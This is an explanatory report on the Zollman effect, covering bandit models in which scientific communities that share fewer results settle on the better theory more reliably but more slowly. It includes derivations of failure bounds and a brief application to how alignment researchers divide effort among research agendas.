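# When sparse communication helps a scientific community, and whether AI alignment research is such a case

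## The model and the original result

In computer models of science, a community whose members see only some of one another's results can settle on the better of two theories more often than a community whose members see all of them. This is called the Zollman effect, after the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who described it for small groups of simulated scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). It contradicts the natural assumption that sharing more data with more researchers can only help. However, the groups that share less take longer to reach an answer.

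### Two drugs

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) introduces the problem with a group of clinicians who all treat the same disease. They know from experience how often drug X works, but nobody yet knows how often a new drug, Y, works. Each clinician prescribes the drug she thinks is better, records how her patients do and hears from colleagues about theirs. If these results convince her that the other drug is better, she switches.

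Evidence about Y comes only from patients who take Y, so a clinician who goes back to X stops adding to it. If all the clinicians go back to X, the evidence stops, and whether Y is actually better no longer affects what they prescribe.

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a gambler faces two machines with different odds and can learn a machine's odds only by playing it. A bandit model of science treats researchers as such gamblers. They repeatedly choose between options with uncertain success rates, and they learn only about options that somebody tries. The options can be drugs, theories or experimental methods, so long as working on one produces successes and failures that are evidence of how good it is.

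### One round of the model

Option A corresponds to drug X and succeeds with probability 0.5, which every agent knows. Option B corresponds to drug Y and succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε. Here ε (epsilon) is the payoff gap, the difference in success rate between the two options. The agents know the size of the gap, but not whether B succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. An agent's credence is her degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that B is the better option.

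The computer gives each agent a random starting credence. After that the model runs in rounds, and every round has the same steps:

1. Each agent picks the option she thinks better: B if her credence is above 0.5, A if it is below.
2. She tries that option n times and counts the successes.
3. She shows the count to her neighbours, meaning the agents with whom she has a link, and sees theirs.
4. She updates her credence by Bayes' rule, using every count she has seen, her own included.

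These agents are simpler than real scientists in at least two ways. They never try the option they think is worse just to learn about it. They also learn only from results, not from each other's choices. A real scientist who noticed that a neighbour had given up on B could infer that the neighbour had received bad news from someone further away, but an agent in the model does not.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose the gap is large (ε = 0.1), so that B succeeds either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and the batch is small (n = 10). An agent with credence 0.55 tries B ten times and gets four successes. Each success is 1.5 times as likely if B is the better option (0.6 against 0.4), and each failure is 1.5 times as likely if B is the worse one. Four of the failures cancel the four successes, and the remaining two divide her odds on B by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Her odds fall from 0.55/0.45,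 or 1.22, to 0.54, which is a credence of 0.35, so she chooses A in the next round. This may well be a mistake, because even if B succeeds 60 percent of the time, a batch of ten will contain four or fewer successes about one time in six.

Using the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, simplifies the calculation because evidence adds and subtracts. Log-odds of zero mean that an agent is undecided. The agent above went from 0.20 to −0.61, a change of −0.81, and a neighbour who saw the same ten trials would change by the same amount wherever she started. Each success of B adds ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε)] to an agent's log-odds, which is about 4ε when ε is small, and each failure subtracts the same amount. If B is the better option, n trials yield on average 2εn more successes than failures, so the average shift towards the truth is about 4ε × 2εn = 8ε²n. This quantity, the information per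 researcher-round, is the average effect of one agent's trials of B in one round on the log-odds of anyone who sees them.

Rosenstock and colleagues report that Zollman's simulations used ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, so the agents had to distinguish a success rate of 50.1 percent from one of 49.9 percent. The information per researcher-round is only 0.008, while chance typically moves the log-odds by about 0.13 in a single batch. As a result, a batch of 1,000 trials of the better option makes it look like the worse one about 46 percent of the time.

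### How a community gets stuck

Suppose a run of such batches pushes every agent's credence below 0.5, so that everyone chooses A. A succeeds half the time whether B is better or worse, so its results provide no evidence about B. Credences therefore stop changing, and the community never returns to B, even though B is better. A community that wrongly favours B tends to correct its mistake, because it keeps testing B and collecting evidence against it. Zollman reports that when A is better, communities always end up with A, and the pattern of links affects only how long they take.

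He uses an example of four medical researchers to show how little bad luck it takes to get stuck. Their credences that a new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and only the two above 0.5 try it. The treatment is in fact better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, one that has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four then meet and pool their evidence, and their credences drop to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Since none of them is now above 0.5, they will not test the treatment again.

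The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, and none of the four researchers has reasoned badly. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her credence under Bayes' rule would have been 0.564 (a footnote in the paper gives 0.5621, apparently an error), and she would have run another round of trials. Her colleague at 0.51 would have given up either way.

### Who sees whom

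The underlying model comes from economics. Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, studied societies in which each agent learns from her own experience and that of her neighbours. They proved that if a chain of links connects every pair of agents, all agents earn the same payoff in the long run. So if the options differ in payoff, everyone ends up choosing the same one, though not necessarily the best.

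Their working-paper version, *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), contains the two-option set-up with A and B. In one example, infinitely many agents stand in a line, and each sees only the agent on either side. This society is certain to find the better option, B. Bala and Goyal then add a "Royal Family", a small set of agents whom everyone observes. With some probability, the whole society then ends up with A, even if every agent starts out in favour of B and infinitely many of them try it. A long enough run of bad results from the Royal Family outweighs whatever good results anyone has gathered locally, so everyone switches to A and no one produces further evidence about B.

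Zollman saw two difficulties in carrying this over to science. Real communities are finite, and any finite group has some chance of going wrong, so the contrast might not survive. And the Royal Family changes two things at once, since it adds links and also makes some agents far more influential than others. To separate these he compared three networks:

- In the complete network, every agent sees every other agent's results.
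- In the wheel, one agent at the hub exchanges results with everybody, and the others form a ring around her in which each also sees the agents on either side.
- In the cycle, the agents form a ring with no hub, and each sees the results of two neighbours only.

The wheel is a small-scale version of the Royal Family network. If unequal influence were the problem, the complete network should do well, because everyone in it is equally influential.

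### The 2007 simulations

Zollman made B the better option, unknown to the agents, and drew their starting credences at random between 0 and 1. A run ended when every agent had chosen A, or when every agent's credence that B was better had passed 0.9999, at which point a reversal was too unlikely to matter. He ran 10,000 simulations for each case, with communities of 3 to 10 agents, and every run finished.

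The cycle was the most reliable, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With three agents the cycle and the complete network are identical, so comparing them requires at least four. For ten agents at ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the complete network settles on the better option in about 89 percent of runs and the cycle in about 97 percent. Rosenstock and colleagues call this difference between the cycle and the complete network the "Zollman effect"; here it is about 8 percentage points. The difference looks larger when expressed as a fall in the failure rate from about 11 percent to about 3 percent.

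To test the result beyond three networks, Zollman also simulated every possible connected network of three to six agents. Among those with six, the best single predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that are present. Six agents can have 15 links; the complete network has all of them and the cycle has 6, a density of 0.4. Agents in denser networks found the better option less often. Only one other statistic improved the prediction, the extent to which an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another, and lower values again went with more success. How unevenly the links were distributed among the agents did not correlate with success. At least for small groups, then, the Royal Family did worse because of its number of links rather than their unequal distribution.

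Four of the five most reliable six-agent networks had so few links that removing any one of them would have split the community in two. The five fastest were all complete or within three links of being complete. Speed here means the average number of rounds a community needed to reach the right answer, counting only the runs in which it got there. The complete network was much faster than the cycle, with the wheel in between, because links spread good results as efficiently as bad ones. The difference widened with size, since larger complete networks took less time while larger cycles and wheels took more. Among the most reliable networks, a small gain in accuracy sometimes required many more rounds.

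If a community has to get the right answer however long it takes, Zollman would limit what its members see, without cutting anyone off completely. If time is short, or if the initial opinions are probably close to the truth already, he would connect everybody.

He also warned against giving much weight to the absolute success rates, which change with the assumed payoffs. He wrote in a footnote that the ordering of the three networks held at any setting of the parameters. That claim was too strong, since Rosenstock and colleagues later found no detectable difference between the cycle and the complete network over most of the settings they tried.

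The model interested philosophers partly because of an older debate about the division of labour in science. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens had asked how a community can keep people working on theories that look unpromising, in case one of them is right. They argued that a scientist may pursue an unlikely theory for the credit she would get if it succeeded. Zollman found this solution uncomfortable because it has scientists pursuing theories they believe to be false. In his model, every agent works on whatever she thinks best, and the labour stays divided for a while because different agents have seen different evidence.

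### The 2010 version

In 2010 Zollman published a second version of the model, which drops the assumption that B can have only two success rates. As Rosenstock and colleagues describe it, each agent represents her belief about an option as a beta distribution, a curve over all success rates from 0 to 1 whose shape is set by two numbers, α and β. The mean of the curve, α/(α + β), is the success rate she expects. After s successes in n trials, she adds s to α and n − s to β. Zollman drew the starting values at random from between 0 and 4, low enough for a single batch of trials to outweigh them. He ran each simulation for 10,000 rounds and checked whether every agent had found the better option.

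Both options are uncertain in this version, so agents also learn about A when they try it. They can still get stuck on the worse option. Suppose B succeeds 80 percent of the time and A 75 percent, but an agent expects 25 percent from B and 75 percent from A. She tries A, gets about what she expected and has no reason ever to try B. The networks ranked in the same order as before, so the 2007 result did not depend on limiting agents to two possibilities.

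Zollman's 2010 work also introduced the term "transient diversity" for what a sparse network supplies, a period in which a community keeps testing several options before it agrees on one. Agents who see few results change one another's minds slowly, so a few of them are likely to keep testing B through a run of poor results, and their neighbours can return to it later. Zollman illustrated this with the long neglect of the bacterial theory of peptic ulcers. The diversity must also be temporary. Firm starting beliefs can keep a community divided for a while too, but when Zollman combined very firm beliefs with sparse links, many communities had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, and he counted those runs as failures.

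### The same choice in alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers divide their effort among agendas, which are lines of alignment research that compete for people and money. It is hard to know whether an agenda will succeed before somebody has put time into it, and an agenda that everybody leaves produces no further results. So if alignment researchers all react to the same early disappointments, they could drop a sound agenda, much as the four medical researchers dropped the better treatment. How likely that is depends on how much the agendas differ in promise, how much a round of work on one of them reveals, and how many people test it independently. Nobody appears to have measured any of these for alignment.

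## Why full sharing can settle a question too early

In a complete network every agent sees the same results, so a run of bad luck reaches everyone. If the results are bad enough to make even the agent most confident in B stop testing it, everyone stops, and nobody runs the trials that would show the results were bad luck. In a sparse network the same results reach only a few agents, and the others keep testing. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, still explains the effect this way: when people behave differently from one another, the group is less likely to abandon an option prematurely but takes longer to agree.

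This failure is easy to confuse with herding, but it has a different cause. In a standard herding model, which the survey describes, people take turns drawing a few marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Each person hears the earlier announcements but does not see the earlier draws. After three people have said "red", a fourth who has drawn two blue marbles and one red does best to say "red" as well, and nobody after her learns what she drew. The group goes wrong because people can't see each other's draws, so sharing the draws would help. In the bandit model, a community can go wrong even when everyone sees every result, because its beliefs determine which evidence it collects next.

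### Everyone moves together

A batch of results shifts the log-odds of everyone who sees it by the same amount. In a complete network, everyone sees every batch, so the differences between agents' log-odds never change, and the agent who starts out most optimistic about B stays the most optimistic.

Zollman's four medical researchers start with log-odds of −0.71, −0.04, 0.04 and 0.66. The two discouraging results together subtract 0.81 from each, which leaves −1.52, −0.85, −0.77 and −0.15. Research on the new treatment continues as long as the most optimistic researcher stays above zero, because she keeps testing it and her results can raise the others' log-odds above zero. Here even she has fallen below zero, so testing stops.

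So a fully connected community fails exactly when the shared evidence pushes its most optimistic member below zero. The chance of failure depends on where she starts and how bad the evidence gets.

### How likely failure is

Suppose B is the better option and the most optimistic agent starts with a credence c above 0.5 that it is. The chance that the community ever gives up on B is at most (1 − c)/c. This upper limit is 67 percent if she starts at 0.6, 33 percent at 0.75 and 11 percent at 0.9.

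The proof tracks the likelihood ratio of the false hypothesis to the true one, which is the probability of the results so far if B were the worse option, divided by their probability if B were the better one. The ratio equals 1 before any trials, and misleading results raise it.

1. Take a payoff gap of ε = 0.1. A success of B multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and a failure multiplies it by 0.6/0.4, or one and a half.
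2. Since B really is better, successes come 60 percent of the time. The average multiplier is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The same cancellation occurs for any ε.
3. The average of the ratio over all possible histories therefore stays at 1, however many trials the agents run. It stays at 1 even though earlier results affect who tests B next, and even if testing stops at a moment that depends on the results.
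4. The most optimistic agent starts with odds of c/(1 − c) in favour of B. She drops below even odds when the ratio rises above c/(1 − c), and testing then stops with the ratio at that level or higher.
5. The failed histories alone contribute at least (chance of failure) × c/(1 − c) to the average. The other histories cannot contribute less than zero, and the total is 1. So the chance of failure is at most (1 − c)/c.

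When evidence arrives in small steps, the true chance of failure is close to this limit. In the failed histories, the ratio ends only slightly above c/(1 − c). In the others, testing continues forever and the ratio shrinks towards zero, so they add almost nothing to the average. With larger steps, the ratio can end well above c/(1 − c), and the chance of failure is then further below the limit.

The bound comes from a generalisation of a result D. Kerridge published in 1963, which limits how often a Bayesian will have a low credence in the truth when she stops collecting data, whatever rule she uses for stopping. Kerridge assumed that all the hypotheses were equally plausible at the start. Fowlie (2021) gives a short proof without this assumption in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, and setting "low" at 0.5 in the resulting formula gives (1 − c)/c. The calculations below apply this bound to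 Zollman's communities, using his assumptions. They are original to this report, and no published version appears to exist.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) is the closest published work on communities of this kind. Its agents arrive one at a time, see everything that happened before, and choose whichever option they think is more likely to succeed. Suppose the agents initially expect option 1 to succeed more often than option 2 by a margin of 0.1. That expected margin changes as results come in, but its average over all possible results stays at 0.1. Nobody chooses option 2 unless the margin falls to zero or below, and the margin can never rise above 1. The average can therefore stay at 0.1 only if there is at least a 10 percent chance that nobody ever tries option 2.

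This is a minimum chance of neglect, whereas the (1 − c)/c bound is a maximum chance of error. It also counts cases in which neglecting option 2 is the right choice. But the theorem holds even when both options are uncertain, for any success rates the agents consider possible. Permanent neglect can therefore occur under full sharing without Zollman's simplifying assumption that everyone already knows how good A is.

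### The four researchers again

The 16 percent chance of losing the better treatment in Zollman's example covers only the first round. Suppose the four researchers continue with experiments of the same kind and pool all their results. Each experiment gives an encouraging result with probability 0.6 and a discouraging one with probability 0.4. Research then stops when discouraging results outnumber encouraging ones by two, at which point the likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Because the likelihood ratio must average 1, the chance of this ever happening is 1/2.25, or 44 percent. This is below the bound of 0.34/0.66, or 52 percent, because two discouraging results take the most optimistic researcher's odds from 1.94 to 0.86, rather than exactly to even.

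Now suppose they never see one another's results. The researcher at 0.51 gives up once her discouraging results outnumber her encouraging ones, which eventually happens with probability 2/3. The researcher at 0.66 gives up once her discouraging results outnumber her encouraging ones by two, which happens with probability 4/9, the same 44 percent as before. Because their results are now independent, both give up with probability 2/3 × 4/9, or 30 percent, so somebody is still testing the better treatment in 70 percent of cases instead of 56 percent.

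The most optimistic researcher is just as likely to give up alone as in the group. The gain comes entirely from her colleague at 0.51. Under full sharing, this colleague added nothing to the group's resilience, because any evidence that made the more optimistic researcher give up would already have made the colleague give up.

### Ten agents who share everything

In Zollman's simulations the starting credences are random, so the bound has to be averaged over them. With ten agents, the chance that all ten start below some value x is x¹⁰. The highest credence therefore has probability density 10x⁹, and its average is about 0.91. The community can fail in two ways:

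- All ten agents start below 0.5, and nobody ever tests B. The chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.
- At least one starts above 0.5, but the evidence later defeats the most optimistic. The chance is the integral of 10x⁹ × (1 − x)/x from 0.5 to 1, or about 0.110.

Together these give a failure rate of 0.111 and a success rate of 0.889. The simulated complete network succeeded in about 89 percent of runs. Overshoot should make the true failure rate lower than the calculated rate, but only slightly, because a batch of 1,000 trials typically moves the log-odds by 0.13.

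For N agents, the same sum is (1 − 0.5ᴺ⁻¹)/(N − 1). With 100 agents, the predicted failure rate is about 1/99, for a success rate of 98.99 percent. Rosenstock and colleagues simulated a complete network of that size and found a success rate of 99.12 percent. Two matches with simulations do not test the formula at every setting, but they suggest that the loss of the most optimistic member accounts for nearly all the failures of a complete network.

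The bound also holds for sparse networks, because a community with any pattern of links can abandon B only if its initially most optimistic member does, and steps 1 to 5 apply to the results she sees. So when evidence comes in small steps, the complete network is about as unreliable as a connected network of these agents can be. This is consistent with Rosenstock and colleagues' remark that the cycle's advantage sometimes vanished but never reversed in all their variations of this model.

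### Ten agents who share nothing

The cycle has no equally simple formula, because each agent sees a different, partly overlapping set of results. The opposite extreme, in which ten agents work in complete isolation, gives a rough benchmark.

An isolated agent with a random starting credence c begins below 0.5 half the time, and then she never tests B and so fails. In the other half of cases, she fails with probability close to (1 − c)/c, which adds 0.193 to her overall chance of failure when averaged over all starting points. Her total chance of failure is ln 2, or 0.693, much higher than that of any network Zollman studied. But ten such agents succeed or fail independently, so the chance that they all fail is 0.693¹⁰, or 0.026. At least one of them ends up with the better option 97.4 percent of the time. The simulated cycle succeeded in about 97 percent of runs.

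The agreement is suggestive, but the benchmark is only a heuristic, because members of a cycle do share results. Neighbours see some of the same misleading batches, so they are more likely to give up on B together than isolated agents would be. But an agent who has given up on B still sees her neighbours' results and can return to it, and one who started below 0.5 can begin testing it. These effects seem to roughly cancel for ten agents at Zollman's settings, but they may not elsewhere.

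Bala and Goyal prove something similar without assuming isolation. They call two agents "locally independent" if their neighbourhoods do not overlap, so no trial is visible to both. If an agent starts out optimistic enough about the best option and has a limited number of neighbours, there is some minimum chance, λ, that the evidence she sees never becomes bad enough to make her leave it. If k such agents are all locally independent of one another, the chance that all of them leave the best option is at most (1 − λ)ᵏ, which shrinks with each agent added.

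A complete network of any size has at most one locally independent agent, because all the neighbourhoods are the same. The same limit applies to any network with a Royal Family. A circle of ten agents can have three. Bala and Goyal also simulated circles of different sizes and found that the failure rate fell almost exactly exponentially as the circle grew, as expected if chance results in distant parts of the circle are independent.

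To find the mechanism, Zollman compared 100 runs of the complete six-agent network with 100 runs of the most reliable six-agent network, which is sparse. When the agents testing B had worse results than expected, about four times as many agents switched options in the complete network as in the sparse one. When only one agent was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no testers left in the next round. These differences are large, though the sample is small. A round with one tester produces only one new batch of evidence in either network, so Zollman attributes the second difference to beliefs that were already closer to 0.5 in the complete network. This makes sense given the log-odds, because the last tester in a complete network has seen every bad result that drove the others away, while the last tester in a sparse network may have missed most of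 them.

### Separate luck and a remaining link

The benefit of sparse sharing therefore depends on agents getting unlucky samples independently of one another. Suppose the ten isolated agents all got the same sequence of successes and failures. Any sequence that made the most optimistic agent give up on B would make the others give up on it too, and the chance that nobody ended up with B would rise from 2.6 percent to 11 percent, the same as in the complete network. Limiting communication protects a community against random error in its members' samples, but not against an error they all share, such as one caused by a badly calibrated instrument.

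Separation alone is also not enough. The 97.4 percent figure counts a community as successful if even one agent ends up with B. On average, only about three of ten isolated agents would, and all ten would do so less than once in 100,000 attempts. The cycle succeeds about as often under a much stricter standard, which requires every agent to become almost certain that B is better.

In a connected community, a single agent who never stops testing B is enough to convince everyone eventually, though this can take a long time in a large sparse network. She keeps producing evidence, which over time favours B. Her neighbours see all of it, so they eventually start testing B too, and their results convince their own neighbours. This is the reasoning behind Bala and Goyal's theorem that everyone in a connected society earns the same payoff in the long run, and they use it to complete their proof about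 locally independent agents.

Evidence from an agent who is still testing B can't reach the rest of the community if no links connect them. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports simulations on several kinds of network, with 10,000 runs for each. One kind had randomly placed links, and at the chosen settings it usually consisted of separate, unconnected pieces. If nobody in a piece tested B, the agents there had no way to change their minds, so the community as a whole could not reach the correct consensus.

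But the links do not all have to exist at the same time. The same study used NetSense, a dataset of real contacts, to build a network whose links appeared and disappeared. The community could reach the correct consensus in this changing network, but was very unlikely to do so when the links were frozen at a single moment. Occasional contact was enough to spread evidence even between groups that were disconnected most of the time.

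## Which payoff gaps, data volumes and community sizes produce the effect

Zollman found the effect in communities of at most ten agents, with a payoff gap of 0.001 and batches of 1,000 trials (called the original settings below). Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other values and found that the cycle beats the complete network by a noticeable margin only when the payoff gap is small, each agent collects little data per round and the community is small. As any of these three quantities grows, the complete network succeeds more often, until the cycle can barely improve on it.

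### What they varied

They tried success rates for B from 0.501 to 0.7, or payoff gaps of 0.001 to 0.2. A footnote gives the range of n as 1 to 6,000, though one of their plots extends to 10,000. Community size ran from 4 to 100. They ran at least 10,000 simulations at each setting and compared only the cycle and the complete network, reasoning that any benefit from sparse links should show up in that comparison. A smaller set of runs with the 2010 version of the model, in which both options are uncertain, gave similar results.

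The simulations probably did not cover this range evenly. Computing power limited some of the work, and runs with small gaps, small batches or large cycles took longest. This made it hardest to explore small gaps and small batches, where the effect is largest.

### A larger payoff gap, or more data

With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage is about 8 percentage points at ε = 0.001. It falls below 2 points at ε = 0.01 and is zero from ε = 0.025 upwards. In a 2016 draft of the same paper, Rosenstock and colleagues used six agents and found an advantage of about 2 points at ε = 0.01 and effectively none from ε = 0.03. Even ε = 0.025 would look like a small gap to a clinician, since the better drug helps 525 patients in 1,000 and the old one helps 500.

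Rosenstock and colleagues varied the amount of data, n, from 10 to 10,000, with ten agents and ε = 0.01. The effect grew as n fell.

This happens because agents with small batches reconsider their choice more often, not because they end up with less data. Whatever the batch size, agents need about the same total number of trials to reach a firm belief. An agent in a cycle sees three batches per round, her own and her two neighbours'. If she needs 1,200 trials, she gets them in 20 rounds when n = 20 and in 4 rounds when n = 100 (the paper has 12 rounds, apparently a slip). With the smaller batches she therefore reconsiders her choice 20 times instead of 4, and each time she might drop B because of a short run of bad luck.

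### Combining the gap and the batch size

The information per researcher-round, 8ε²n, is the average shift in log-odds from one agent's trials of B, and it combines the payoff gap and the batch size. The shift varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4ε√n, so its variance is about 16ε²n, twice the average. Since 8ε²n determines both the average shift and its spread, two settings with the same value should produce nearly the same failure rates, even if ε and n are very different. If the gap is ten times smaller, batches must be a hundred times larger to keep 8ε²n the same.

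This use of 8ε²n as a scale is new here, as are the calculations below that rely on it. No published study of the model appears to use it. For ten agents, it lines up with the simulations as follows:

| Payoff gap (ε) | Trials per round (n) | Information per researcher-round (8ε²n) | Chance that one batch makes B look worse | Zollman effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.008 | 46% | about 8 points |
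| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 25% | under 2 points |
| 0.025 | 1,000 | 5 | 5% | none detected |

Ten trials at ε = 0.01 also give a scale of 0.008, so each network should do about as well as it does at the original settings. Raising n from 10 to 10,000 at ε = 0.01 increases the scale from 0.008 to 8. Raising ε from 0.001 to about 0.03 at n = 1,000 increases it over the same range, and the effect shrinks in both cases.

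Whether a payoff gap counts as "nearly equal" therefore depends on the batch size, n. With ten agents, the effect drops below 2 points at a value of about 0.8, which corresponds to a payoff gap of ε = √(0.1/n). That gap is 0.01 for batches of 1,000 and 0.1 for batches of ten. Success rates of 60 and 50 percent are close for a clinic that treats ten patients between meetings but far apart for one that treats a thousand.

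*Ignorance in Social Networks* provides an outside check. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports new simulations of the same model, including how many rounds complete networks took on average to agree on the right answer. For 16 agents the averages were:

- 5,121 rounds at ε = 0.001 and n = 16
- 1,287 rounds at ε = 0.001 and n = 64
- 53 rounds at ε = 0.01 and n = 16
- 14 rounds at ε = 0.01 and n = 64

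If 8ε²n determines the speed of learning, multiplying it by the number of rounds should always give the same product. The four products are 0.66, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.72, although the slowest case took more than 350 times as long as the fastest. With 64 agents, the products lie between 0.20 and 0.26. These results confirm the scale only for speed. Using it for reliability depends on the argument about averages and spreads, and on the match with the few success rates that Rosenstock and colleagues report.

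### Why small steps are dangerous

A fully connected community gives up on B when the shared evidence pushes its most optimistic member below even odds. Consider a typical community of ten. Five members start out testing B, and the most optimistic has a credence of 0.93, or log-odds of 2.6. With 1,000 trials per round, her prospects depend on the gap:

- At ε = 0.001, the five batches together shift her log-odds by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A single round has practically no chance of taking her below zero. But the community needs more than a hundred rounds to become sure of B, and bad luck can build up over that time. Her eventual chance of giving up is close to the (1 − c)/c limit, which for her is 7 percent.
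- At ε = 0.01, the average shift is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.8. She has about a 1 percent chance of giving up in the first round. If she survives it, she will probably be so confident that later bad luck can hardly reach her.
- At ε = 0.025, the average shift is 25 and the standard deviation is 7. Her chance of giving up in the first round is about 1 in 20,000.

Communities that begin with only one or two testers run a higher risk at every gap because they pool less data, but the pattern is the same. The less information each round provides, the longer a community stays in the period when it could make a mistake, and the more times it checks whether to stop.

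The effect also has an upper limit. At the original settings, the steps are already small and the complete network of ten fails at close to the maximum rate. Reducing the payoff gap to 0.0001 would therefore barely change the success rates, but the community would need about a hundred times as many rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average number of rounds a community took to agree. They found that the effect tended to be larger in settings where agreement took longer, both among small communities (6, 10 and 20 agents) and among large ones (50 and 100). That relationship should level off among the slowest settings, where a harder problem delays agreement without increasing the effect.

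### Community size

At the original payoff gap and batch size, the effect is largest with around ten agents and shrinks in larger communities. With 100 agents, the complete network succeeds in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in 100 percent.

A simple benchmark reproduces this rise and fall. It uses two failure rates derived in the previous section for evidence that arrives in small steps. A complete network fails with probability (1 − 0.5ᴺ⁻¹)/(N − 1), and N isolated agents, which stand in for the cycle, all end up on the worse option with probability (ln 2)ᴺ.

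| Agents (N) | Complete network fails | All isolated agents fail | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29.2% | 23.1% | 6.1 |
| 6 | 19.4% | 11.1% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 11.1% | 2.6% | 8.5 |
| 20 | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 |

As proportions, the gaps are 0.083 for six agents, 0.085 for ten, 0.052 for twenty and 0.010 for a hundred. The largest gap is 0.088, for eight agents. The simulated differences were about 0.08 for ten agents and 0.009 for a hundred, so the benchmark is close to the simulations where the two can be compared. It is less reliable for very small communities. With three agents, the cycle and the complete network are the same, so the gap should be zero, but the formulas give 0.042.

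In the draft, Rosenstock and colleagues say the effect is weaker in the smallest communities because the networks are almost the same. With four agents, each sees two others in the cycle and three in the complete network. The table suggests that the effect is also weaker because very small communities often fail however they communicate. In one out of 16 four-agent communities, nobody starts out testing B, so there are no results to share and no pattern of links can help.

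The cycle's advantage in percentage points shrinks in larger communities because large complete networks rarely fail. With 100 agents, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 percent of runs, so it failed about 88 times in every 10,000. The cycle prevented essentially all of those failures, whereas with ten agents it prevented roughly three in four.

### Why large communities rarely fail

Rosenstock and colleagues say large communities are reliable because more agents produce more results per round, and a large pool of results is seldom misleading. The derivation suggests that starting beliefs are the reason instead. If credences start out uniformly random between 0 and 1, the highest of N credences averages N/(N + 1), or 0.91 in a group of ten and 0.99 in a group of a hundred. It takes much worse luck to discourage an agent who starts at 0.99 than one who starts at 0.91.

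At the original settings, the confident optimist accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The formula for the complete network does not include the amount of data, yet its prediction for 100 agents differs from the simulated result by barely more than the sampling error in 10,000 runs.

Pooled data matters more when the gap is wider. At ε = 0.01, a typical community of 100 has about 50 members testing B in the first round. Their pooled results raise everyone's log-odds on B by 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 9. The most optimistic member starts with log-odds of about 5, so her chance of giving up on B in that round is less than one in a million, compared with about 1 percent in the typical community of ten. This fits a remark in the draft by Rosenstock and colleagues that in large communities even a small increase in B's success rate can eliminate the effect.

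### If everyone starts with similar beliefs

The confident optimist exists only because the model draws starting credences from the whole range between 0 and 1. With a hundred draws, at least one agent will almost certainly be nearly convinced of B before seeing any evidence. A real community whose members have all read the same inconclusive trials may have no such optimist.

Suppose that all credences start between 0.4 and 0.6. The most optimistic member then starts at 0.6 or below, however many people join. At 0.6, the (1 − c)/c limit on the chance of failure is 67 percent, and it is higher for anyone less optimistic. Any improvement from a larger community therefore has to come from pooled data.

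In the simplest case, every agent starts at exactly 0.6. In a complete network, the agents then hold identical beliefs throughout, so they all test B until they all stop. At the original settings, treating the shifts as normally distributed, a community of ten fails about 52 percent of the time and a community of 100 about 28 percent. The larger community does better because its pooled results move log-odds by 0.8 per round on average, compared with 0.08 for the community of ten. If each of its members collected 100 trials per round instead of 1,000, its pooled results would also move log-odds by only 0.08, and it would also fail about 52 percent of the time. As the number of trials per round falls further, the failure rate approaches 67 percent for a community of any size.

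An isolated agent who starts with a belief of 0.6 is no less likely to give up, but the chance that all ten such agents give up is under 2 percent. The benchmark gap for ten agents is therefore about 50 points, compared with 8.5 points when starting beliefs are random. For a hundred agents, the gap is about 28 points, compared with 1 point for random starting beliefs.

Nobody appears to have simulated this case, and a cycle may capture only part of the gap, because neighbours in a cycle share much of their evidence and could give up together. The calculation still weakens the claim that sparse links help only small communities. Rosenstock and colleagues varied the payoff gap, the batch size, the number of agents and the network, but always gave the agents random starting beliefs. If people begin with similar moderate opinions, the effect could persist at community sizes where those simulations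 show almost none.

### The cost in time

For 100 agents at the original settings, Rosenstock and colleagues report that the complete network took 20 rounds on average to agree and the cycle took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, the complete network would agree in under two years and the cycle in about 165. The cycle's chance of being right would be 0.88 percentage points higher.

The figure for the complete network follows almost directly from the scale. The least optimistic of 100 agents typically starts with log-odds of about −5. The run ends when her credence passes 0.9999, or log-odds of 9.2, so she must move by about 14. Once all 100 agents are testing B, they supply 100 × 0.008 = 0.8 per round, so moving her that far would take about 18 rounds. The early rounds are slower because only half the agents are testing B.

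In the cycle, an agent sees at most three batches per round, together worth 0.024. Moving by 14 would take her about 600 rounds even if she and both her neighbours tested B the whole time. Many agents also see no evidence at first, because they and their neighbours all prefer A. Such an agent learns nothing about B until a neighbour switches to B, and B can spread only from neighbour to neighbour around the ring. Larger cycles therefore take longer, while larger complete networks finish sooner.

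*Ignorance in Social Networks* reports an even wider difference for 64 agents, with 419 rounds for the complete network and 109,127 for the cycle at ε = 0.001 and n = 64 trials per round. But the figure for the cycle looks too high. If the 1,977 rounds for 100 agents are right, scaling them to these settings gives about 31,000 rounds, and a cycle of 64 agents should need fewer. The reported figure would fit if the agents had run 16 trials per round instead of 64. It supports the conclusion that large cycles are very slow, but not a precise ratio between the two networks.

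### Does the cycle always come out ahead?

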